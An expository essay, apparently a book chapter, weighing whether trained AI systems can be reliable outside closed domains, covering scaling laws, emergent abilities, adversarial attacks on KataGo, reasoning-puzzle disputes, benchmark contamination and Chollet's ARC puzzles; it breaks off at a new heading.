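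Chen could fairly cite the programming tool as support for his view. The program does the sum by brute force, and the LLM only turns the question into code. He recommends a similar division of labour for industry.

### How to close part of a factory

Chen cites a 2024 system by Xu and colleagues that also combines the two methods, with an LLM calling on outside reasoning tools to check its answers. It was right 99.60% of the time on one fairly simple set of questions, but only about 80% on several others. Chen thinks such systems struggle because logic programs need exact statements, while people's requests are inexact and the LLM's restatements of them often are too. His solution is to change the workplace and its vocabulary until the statements can be exact.

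The scheme has seven steps. He doesn't report a trial of it, so the example here is an invented factory that bakes nut and nut-free biscuits on the same lines.

1. Close the domain. The factory picks a fairly independent part of its work, deciding when a line may switch from nut biscuits to nut-free ones. Staff say things like "two's had a good clean". Engineers replace this with a standard language in which "wet clean" and "clear swab" each have one definition. They change the factory as well, marking the places to swab and fitting a lock that stops a line from starting until someone scans the dough. Chen expects closing in manufacturing to involve changes to equipment and procedures, not just to words.
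2. Rewrite the knowledge in the standard language. After nut biscuits, a line may run nut-free biscuits only if it has had a wet clean and then a clear swab. The rules have to settle every case that the language can express, so the factory also needs a rule for a swab that someone has dropped on the floor.
3. Train an industry LLM to put requests into the standard language. "Can we do the plain ones on two? Sanjay's hosed it down" becomes a goal (line 2 may run nut-free biscuits) and a condition (line 2 has had a wet clean). The engineers may need new training data, because the old records describe the factory as it was before the changes.
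4. Build an inference engine out of brute-force components. It checks that the goal and the condition are compatible with the rules, then works out whether the goal follows. In this case it doesn't, because nobody has mentioned a swab.
5. Verify the logic. Engineers use automatic provers to confirm that the engine never reaches a conclusion that could be false when its conditions are true.
6. Verify the system against the domain. Engineers collect representative data and check that what the engine concludes from its rules alone is true in the factory. They might look for traces of nut on lines that have had a wet clean and a clear swab.
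7. Put the system to work. For each request, an engineer who understands both the baking and the software confirms that the LLM's version means what the baker meant. Only then does the engine run.

Chen admits one gap, in the last step. People and LLMs both make mistakes, so a wrong translation can get through. For example, Sanjay may have hosed down line 3, or the engineer may approve the hundredth request of the day without reading it. The engine would then reason correctly from a false statement. Chen says the system fully meets every requirement if this never happens.

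Even with representative data, the check in step 6 can establish only that the rules have been true so far. If a new supplier's chocolate contains traces of hazelnut, the engine will go on approving lines for nut-free biscuits, because its language has no term for where the chocolate came from. No proof about the engine can rule this out, so somebody has to stop suppliers from changing their recipes or notice when they do. The guarantee covers the engine's reasoning, but it covers the biscuits only while people keep the factory a closed environment.

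### Guaranteed correctness and broad competence

The criterion is useful advice for an engineer building the biscuit system, but as a claim about what AI can't do, it risks being true by definition. If the claim is that training works only in closed settings, and a setting counts as closed only if people can collect enough data for training to work, then no success could count against it. If a network learned to translate teenagers' text messages, a defender could reply that the data must have been sufficient and the setting closed after all.

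To avoid this, people have to be able to tell whether a setting is closed before they see how well a network does in it. Chen does say that language isn't closed, and that LLMs therefore can't be logically reliable with it. He has been right so far if reliability means guaranteed correctness, since no LLM comes with a proof that its answers to ordinary questions are true. But by the standard people apply to each other, LLMs have been useful for a wide range of tasks even though language isn't closed.

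A pocket calculator is reliably correct at a few operations, while a good secretary is competent at hundreds of tasks, including unexpected ones, but sometimes makes mistakes. Chen's tests show that LLMs lack a calculator's reliability, but not that they would fail at a secretary's work. Whether they would depends on how often they go wrong, how much harm the mistakes do and how easily someone can catch them.

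Suppose an office sends 100 letters a day, and each takes a person 20 minutes to write. An LLM drafts them all and gets 95 right. Checking takes two minutes a letter, and rewriting the five bad ones takes 100 minutes, so the office spends 300 minutes on its letters instead of 2,000. The 5% error rate fails Chen's standard but hardly matters here. In the biscuit factory, the same error rate could kill someone, and nobody can detect traces of nut by rereading the system's answer.

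A model that scores 99% on a test may still get the next question wrong, and that score is less informative under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in training. Chen is right to want more than a high average score where a mistake could be fatal and nobody would spot it in time. Most office work doesn't carry that risk, so a lower error rate makes more of it worth handing over, even without a guarantee. Chen's argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee zero errors, which doesn't support his claim that LLMs can't get below one error in a thousand.

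## Why might more data and compute produce general ability?

Chen expects that no amount of text will be enough. People who disagree seldom have their own theory of language and mostly argue from the history of AI. The best-known version of their argument is Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin".

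### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton gives four cases. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess by deep search, most researchers were working on programs that used human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, except that the winning programs had also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Programs that used human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Researchers in computer vision used to write programs that looked for edges or cylinders, but neural networks with far less built-in knowledge have replaced them.

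Sutton explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation. Suppose a researcher's hand-written knowledge makes her program as good as one without it that has ten times the computing power. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the same money buys ten times the power within seven years, and the plain program catches up. Her program could use the extra power too, but Sutton thinks built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program and make it worse at using more computation. He advises researchers to build in only search and learning, and to let the program learn about space, objects and other minds itself.

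The chess case is less clear than he suggests, since Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge of the game, and the number of possible move sequences soon grows too large for raw search. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute the gains to more efficient search, for example through learned estimates of who is winning. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, fits the lesson better.

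In all four cases, though, people had already chosen a measure of success, whether it was the result of a game, a correct transcript or the label on a picture. The cases show that computation beats hand-written knowledge at tasks defined in this way, but they are weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has defined.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human design had only moved to other parts of the work. Image-labeling networks start with a convolution stage, which people designed so that the network can recognize a cat anywhere in the frame. People also choose the rest of the architecture, plan the training and label the pictures. Even with all this design, one network for driverless cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't, because people know that stop signs are red, even in odd light. More training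 pictures might fix the problem, but somebody has to collect and label them, and Brooks counts that as another way of building in human knowledge.

Some of this is out of date. Many vision systems now use transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about where objects can appear and learn from more pictures instead, as Sutton would have expected. People still choose the data and the training method, but if customers use one team's network for thousands of tasks, the human work per task is tiny compared with writing rules for each one.

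Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper, because progress in chips was slowing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, but that investment in computing hardware has grown faster over the past ten years, at about 2.5-fold a year. Most of the recent growth in computation has therefore come from companies spending more, rather than from the falling price of computation that Sutton's premise describes.

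### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton doesn't say how much better a program gets with a given amount of extra computation. Scaling laws do, for one narrow measure. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 LLMs of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average loss over a lot of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69, and 10% means 2.30. N is the number of parameters (mostly the network's weights), and D is the number of tokens in training.

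Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can be sure whether "I'd love a cup of" leads to "tea" or "coffee". E is this unavoidable loss. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

The team found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

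1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

and with ten times as many of both, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the second model needs 100 times as much computation. The typical probability it gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to about 16%. Even a perfect predictor would reach only 18%, so the extra computation removes half of the avoidable loss.

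Hoffmann and colleagues built the smaller of these two models, called it Chinchilla, and compared it with Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same amount of computation. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher. Companies had been building larger and larger networks and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

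The formula's constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots on a published graph and refitted the formula in their replication, *Chinchilla Scaling*.

| Case | Loss with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
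| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |

There were two causes. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the published constants were too heavily rounded. The old constants also conflicted with how the team had trained Chinchilla. When a company has spent a fixed amount of computation in the best way, 1% more parameters should reduce the loss as much as 1% more text, which means that

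αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The old constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right for Chinchilla, so by its makers' own formula the model needed more training text. The new constants give about 0.028 on both sides.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the practical advice to increase parameters and text at about the same rate, and found that it holds up. Many companies now depart from it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter is best only if you count just the compute used for training, and that a small model with far more training takes less compute to run afterwards.

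The formula is less accurate at forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted. A figure such as 1.81 for a model with 100 times the computation is therefore a rough estimate.

Even an exact forecast of loss wouldn't be enough to predict a model's skills. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on adding up a bill. If a model learns to add, and its probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002. Learning how people punctuate emails could lower the average far more. The average also covers only text like the training text. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that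 loss helps predict performance on other tasks, but that the connection can break down completely under distribution shift.

### How predicting text could teach other skills

Defenders of scaling expect lower loss to bring other skills with it, because people write about almost everything. A model has to divide to reliably predict the next token after "The bill was £60 and there were five of us, so we each paid £". It needs French to continue a letter in French, and it helps to know how people react to being let down when predicting what a character will say after a friend disappoints her. A network can't store the answers to sentences nobody has written yet, so training favours any skill that helps it predict them.

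This is a plausible reason to expect many skills from one objective, but it doesn't guarantee any particular one. Training also favours shortcuts. A model might learn that people in restaurant stories often pay £12 each and use that to get the right answer without doing any division.

OpenAI tested the idea in 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Until then, engineers had usually needed to train a language model further on thousands of labelled examples before it could do a new task well. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put a few examples in the prompt instead. For example, the prompt might be "milk: fridge, flour: cupboard, peas:", which the model continues with "freezer". Picking up a task from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so it keeps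 nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it equalled or beat the best systems trained specially for the task that also had to answer from memory. Across 42 tests, examples helped large models more than small ones. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and some tests of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

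In-context learning weakens the claim that engineers must close each domain before a trained system can work in it. The user defines the job of putting the shopping away with two examples, without anyone at OpenAI having had to define it, and can define a different job a minute later.

Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. If thousands of web pages explain where food goes, the model may only use "milk: fridge" to identify which familiar task the user wants. The difference hardly matters for putting away groceries, but it would matter for a task unlike anything in the training text, because the model would have to learn it from the examples.

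### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

GPT-3's scores mostly improved smoothly with size, but researchers soon reported exceptions. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They listed 137 such abilities.

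Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a model scores only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.5⁵, or 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that mixing easy and hard questions in one average can also produce an apparent threshold, and recommends switching to a continuous score before claiming to have found one.

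Other researchers used continuous measures and still found a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in their training and compared their scores on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, with their loss instead of their size. It used accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. The models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved on all three measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses another explanation, that some apparently new abilities are really in-context learning, which larger models do better.

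Berti and colleagues think benchmark curves can't settle the question, and want to see a mechanism inside the network that explains the ability. Most of the 137 abilities haven't been tested this way.

Both sides agree that the larger models could do things the smaller ones couldn't. They disagree about how predictable new abilities are. If the sudden jumps in ability come from how tests are scored, a finer measure will show the next ability improving gradually before the jump. If some of the jumps are real, a larger model may gain a skill that nobody forecast, but developers can't count on it gaining the particular skill they want.

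### The trend since GPT-4

Researchers also have trouble tracking progress over several years, because strong models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d, and chooses the numbers so that the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

fits the known results as closely as possible, where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because the tests overlap, the index can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026 that never took the same ones. Genewein and colleagues call this approach, known as benchmark stitching, a sound way to extrapolate across different models and tests.

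On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch put the growth in the best score at 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch page, "AI capabilities progress has sped up", reported that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

The trend is strong evidence that progress hasn't stopped. It is weaker evidence of how well models cope outside closed environments, because benchmarks consist of questions that somebody has written and can mark. Points on the index also don't correspond to everyday abilities, so nobody can say what score a model would need to run a household.

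The index also cannot show that scaling alone caused the rise. A higher score may come from a larger model, better training data or a new training method. The faster growth began the same year OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

### Text, money and a change of method

The method is changing partly because companies are running short of text. Hoffmann and colleagues give one estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and a model with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

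If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens and the network becomes infinitely large, the second term of the scaling formula disappears, but the loss is still 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85. That is worse than the 1.81 from making both the text and the network ten times larger. The formula assumes that the model is trained on most of its text only once, so repeating text might help a little.

People learn from far less language than large models do. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) contrasts GPT-3's data set of about 500 billion tokens with the roughly six million words an average American child hears in a year. At that rate, a child would need tens of thousands of years to hear as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a child also sees and touches things, starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and never learns as many facts as GPT-3. Still, a child can learn what "allergic" means from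 one explanation at a birthday party. Brooks made much the same complaint in 2019 and concluded that something was missing from the method.

AI can generate more text to train on, but Genewein and colleagues point to evidence that models which simply train on their own output stop improving and may get worse. They are more hopeful about having a model use extra computation to search through several answers to a question and keep the best, which the next model can then train on. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, but it could use the rules of Go to determine who had won each game, and there is no comparable test for which of two letters to a grieving neighbour is kinder.

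Simulations can supply more experience in the same way if someone can build a good enough simulator, which is easier for a warehouse than for a family gathering.

Money may run out too. If spending on hardware kept growing 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $1 billion this year would spend about $9.5 trillion ten years from now. Genewein and colleagues use figures which imply that, even if spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware (1.5 times a year) and more efficient algorithms (about 3 times) would still multiply effective computation by about 4.5 times a year. They think AI might earn enough to pay for further growth, but they don't claim to know.

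Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, used to take the most computation, but later stages of training have begun to match or overtake it. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, often ones where a program can check the answer. Companies also let models write out long chains of reasoning or try several solutions, which uses more computation on each question.

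"The Bitter Lesson" recommends search and learning, which covers both trying several solutions and reinforcement learning, though Sutton has since criticised LLMs for learning from what people wrote instead of from experience. But using these methods isn't scaling in the narrow sense of enlarging everything while keeping the basic method. A model that owes much of its success to them therefore can't refute someone who predicted in 2022 that pre-training alone wouldn't be enough.

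*From AGI to ASI* takes a similar view. It mainly covers how AI might develop after it reaches the human level, and it describes four routes: more scaling, a new kind of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Forecasters can fit a model to past data only for the first. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe isn't sufficient to reach the human level, even with reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Systems also need to keep learning after training and to make better decisions in changing situations. Researchers may be able to add these abilities to existing models.

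One possible bottleneck the report lists is that today's models learn mainly from concepts people have already put into words, and more computation might not remove it. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. They are probably right, but no single person could have done it from those books either, because people needed centuries of new observations and experiments. The example may therefore show only that a model, like a physicist, needs more than old books.

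### Marcus, Sutskever and the case for specialists

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law about chips, and may stop holding at any time. He also objected that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them, and recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

The obvious reply is that GPT-4 came out a year later and scores have kept rising, so if there is a wall, it wasn't where he thought. His point about measurement is sound, as the example of adding up a bill shows. He could also say that LLMs that write and run programs are the hybrids he wanted. Defenders of scaling can answer that the network learned to write those programs, so nobody had to write them by hand.

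Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, also argue for more use of symbols. They argue that LLMs reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where people have already worked out exact concepts and rules. They propose replacing one giant model with many small specialists, each trained on examples generated from an explicit map of its field, and another small model that sends each question to the right specialist. This would use less energy, and would suit medicine or law, where experts have already written down much of the knowledge. The proposal is close to Chen's advice to factories and has the same drawback, which is that somebody must first make the map for any field that lacks one. Cyc's builders spent decades trying to do that for common sense.

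Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he did so much to persuade the field to scale. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he compared training text to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet and so a limited supply, and said that pre-training as people knew it would end. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. They do very well on difficult tests, but a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains. He now runs a company that is looking for better training methods, so he has a stake in the answer, as do the companies that sell large models.

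On the supply of data, defenders of scaling can reply that companies can use reinforcement learning and simulations to turn computation into new training data. The Epoch index has also kept rising since Sutskever spoke. But he was complaining about models that pass tests and then fail at ordinary work, and a model can raise its score by practising on tasks that resemble the tests.

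## Can trained systems handle inputs and tasks unlike their training data?

Learning theory gives one possible reason for the failures Sutskever complained about. Its standard guarantee covers only cases that come from the same source as the training examples.

### What learning theory guarantees

Imagine a supermarket that puts cameras over its tills to recognise loose fruit. Its engineers train 1,000 versions of a network, try each on 10,000 photographs they have held back, and keep the version that makes the fewest mistakes. With M versions and n photographs, a standard result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

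true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(M/δ) / 2n)

The true error is the share of photographs the network would get wrong among all those the same source could produce. With δ at 0.05, the last term is about 0.022. If the chosen network got 2% of the photographs wrong, the engineers can be 95% confident that its true error is at most 4.2%.

Theorists apply the same reasoning to training itself, with M as the number of networks that training could have produced. For a large network, M is so big that this simple formula gives no useful guarantee, but the check on held-back photographs still works.

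The proof depends on one assumption, that the held-back photographs are independent random draws from the same distribution as the photographs the network will be given at the tills. In November the shop starts selling persimmons, which the network was never trained on, and they make up a tenth of what customers buy. This change in the inputs is called a distribution shift. If the true error on the old fruit is 2%, the old fruit now contributes 1.8 percentage points of error. The persimmons contribute between 0 and 10 points, so the total is between 1.8% and 11.8%. If everything on sale changed, the proof would put no limit on the error.

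The lack of a guarantee that a trained system will handle unfamiliar inputs doesn't mean it is sure to fail on them, though some critics treat the two as the same. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba of Northeastern University compares two robots that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has rules for adding and multiplying, so it can do any such sum. The other has learned from examples, and he says it "will always fail" on cases outside the distribution of those examples. But a network may or may not learn a procedure that also works on longer sums, and the formula doesn't determine which. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't settle the question either, since it averages over every possible problem. Saba also reports that the LLMs of his day failed at a sliding-tile puzzle and misread sentences about Barcelona, but a few failures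 can't establish that trained systems will always fail.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from Go. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned by playing against itself, so almost all the positions in its training data come from its own games.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns in those games. It could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

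Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then filling the last empty points next to the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to beat the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

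Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the records and learned the trick himself. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their online games. He could win even after giving it nine free stones at the start, a head start with which a professional would practically never lose.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its practice games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one won 47% of its games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was more practice on ring positions. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a series of new attacks. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the old design was causing the weakness. New adversaries beat all three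 defences, usually with another version of the ring.

| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

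An adversary program won 81% of its games against the Go program KataGo, using less than 5% of the computation that went into training KataGo. KataGo was somewhat harder to beat when it had both extra training and plenty of time to search.

A novice can learn to defend against the ring after a short explanation, and its later versions are no harder for people. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings, not that rings in general can be captured. Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same weaknesses.

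This is a difficulty for Chen's criterion, since Go is about as closed as an environment gets. Its rules and measure of success are fixed, but that didn't ensure that training would cover the positions that matter, so a system can face a distribution shift even within a closed environment.

But the conditions were unusually unfavorable to KataGo. Its opponent could search for a weakness over an enormous number of games, and KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats because its weights were frozen. A person who lost forty stones this way would soon be on guard against it. Go players had also been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Such a fault hardly matters to someone who wants a strong practice partner, but it matters a great deal in a system that people try to defeat, such as one that screens payments for fraud.

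### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on larger versions of four familiar puzzles. Reasoning models are LLMs that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
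- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue counters stand in a row with one empty space between the colours, and must swap sides by sliding or jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given arrangement.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and the team analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. When the prompt included a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the reasoning models still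 failed at about the same size as before.

The number of moves alone didn't determine which puzzles were hard. Claude nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. That would make it a failure outside the training distribution, though nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check what was in the data.

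Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, objected to the design of the tests. His best point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. He also thought that models cut their answers short because a full list of moves is long. When he asked instead for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked. He ran only a few trials, and many textbooks contain such programs, so the models may have remembered one.

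His argument about length is weaker. By his estimate of ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, yet most models failed before nine. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and pointed out that the models had made illegal moves, which is different from stopping early. With eight disks, the first mistake came at about move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows a similar failure by a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves. The model puts disk 5 on top of disk 3 at move 23, and at move 63 its output includes the false claim that all the disks have arrived.

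A model's success rate can collapse suddenly on larger puzzles even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes the five-disk tower in 73% of attempts, the eight-disk tower in 8% and the ten-disk tower almost never. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude once got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, and a constant error rate wouldn't depend on the number of disks.

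Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini could handle 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled much more with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time.

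Lawsen was therefore right about River Crossing, and Apple was mostly right about the Tower of Hanoi. But the Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computing, so it doesn't test how a model handles an unfamiliar task. In the experiments, models from the first half of 2025 made slips when they carried out a long procedure without running a program. An LLM that can run programs avoids most of those slips, but Apple excluded such tools to test the reasoning itself.

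### When the test is in the training data

An AI system may answer an old puzzle correctly by recalling the answer from its training data. Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions or answers were in that data. A high score on a contaminated test is not reliable evidence that the system can solve problems it has not seen.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the unfixed code, then writes a fix. Hidden tests determine whether the fix works. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, but announced in February 2026 that it was giving it up, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

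Experienced engineers audited 138 problems that the o3 model didn't reliably solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that weren't in the description. In one case, a correct fix failed unless it contained a function called `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The second finding was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem to see how much they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some original fixes or problem descriptions in detail. Gemini did so for one problem given only its reference number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. One of them needed a setting named exactly `edit_only`, and in its reasoning the model recalled which software release had introduced it.

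Bad tests lower the scores, while contamination raises them because a model that has memorized the answer can pass even an unfair test. If the 82 or so faulty problems were impossible to pass otherwise, a model that hadn't memorized any answers could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much contamination raised the scores, so nobody can correct the old ones, which might be too high or too low as a measure of programming skill.

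OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. The best score on the test's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this test too.

Keeping the questions secret prevents this sort of contamination, but a company can still train a model on thousands of questions of the same type.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

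In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. He argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can raise it to almost any level with enough training data.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a person or system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose one person learns to use an unlabelled washing machine after two washes, and another needs two hundred. If they end up equally good at laundry, they would score the same on a test of skill, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Her two washes would be much less impressive if she had owned the same machine before.

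To measure this he made a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second is identical except that every black area completely surrounded by green has become yellow. A person needs no special knowledge to solve this, only ideas such as "inside" and "outside". Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles shouldn't help.

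Chollet proposes to remedy the weaknesses of neural networks with program synthesis, in which the system searches for a short program that fits the examples. It starts with a library of simple operations, such as finding shapes, rotating them and filling them in. It combines these into programs, runs each one on the example grids and keeps one that gets every cell right. For the puzzle with the green lines, the program might be "find the black areas that don't reach the edge and make them yellow".

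Two or three examples may be enough, since most wrong programs will get some cell wrong. The program also works as well on a large grid as on a small one, whereas the reasoning models did worse as the tower grew.

The drawback is again the combinatorial explosion, since 100 operations allow ten billion five-step programs. Chollet wants a neural network to suggest the likely steps, much as AlphaGo's network suggested moves. If it narrowed each choice to five operations, only 3,125 programs would be left. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this, so he also has a commercial interest in the idea.

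### The record on ARC

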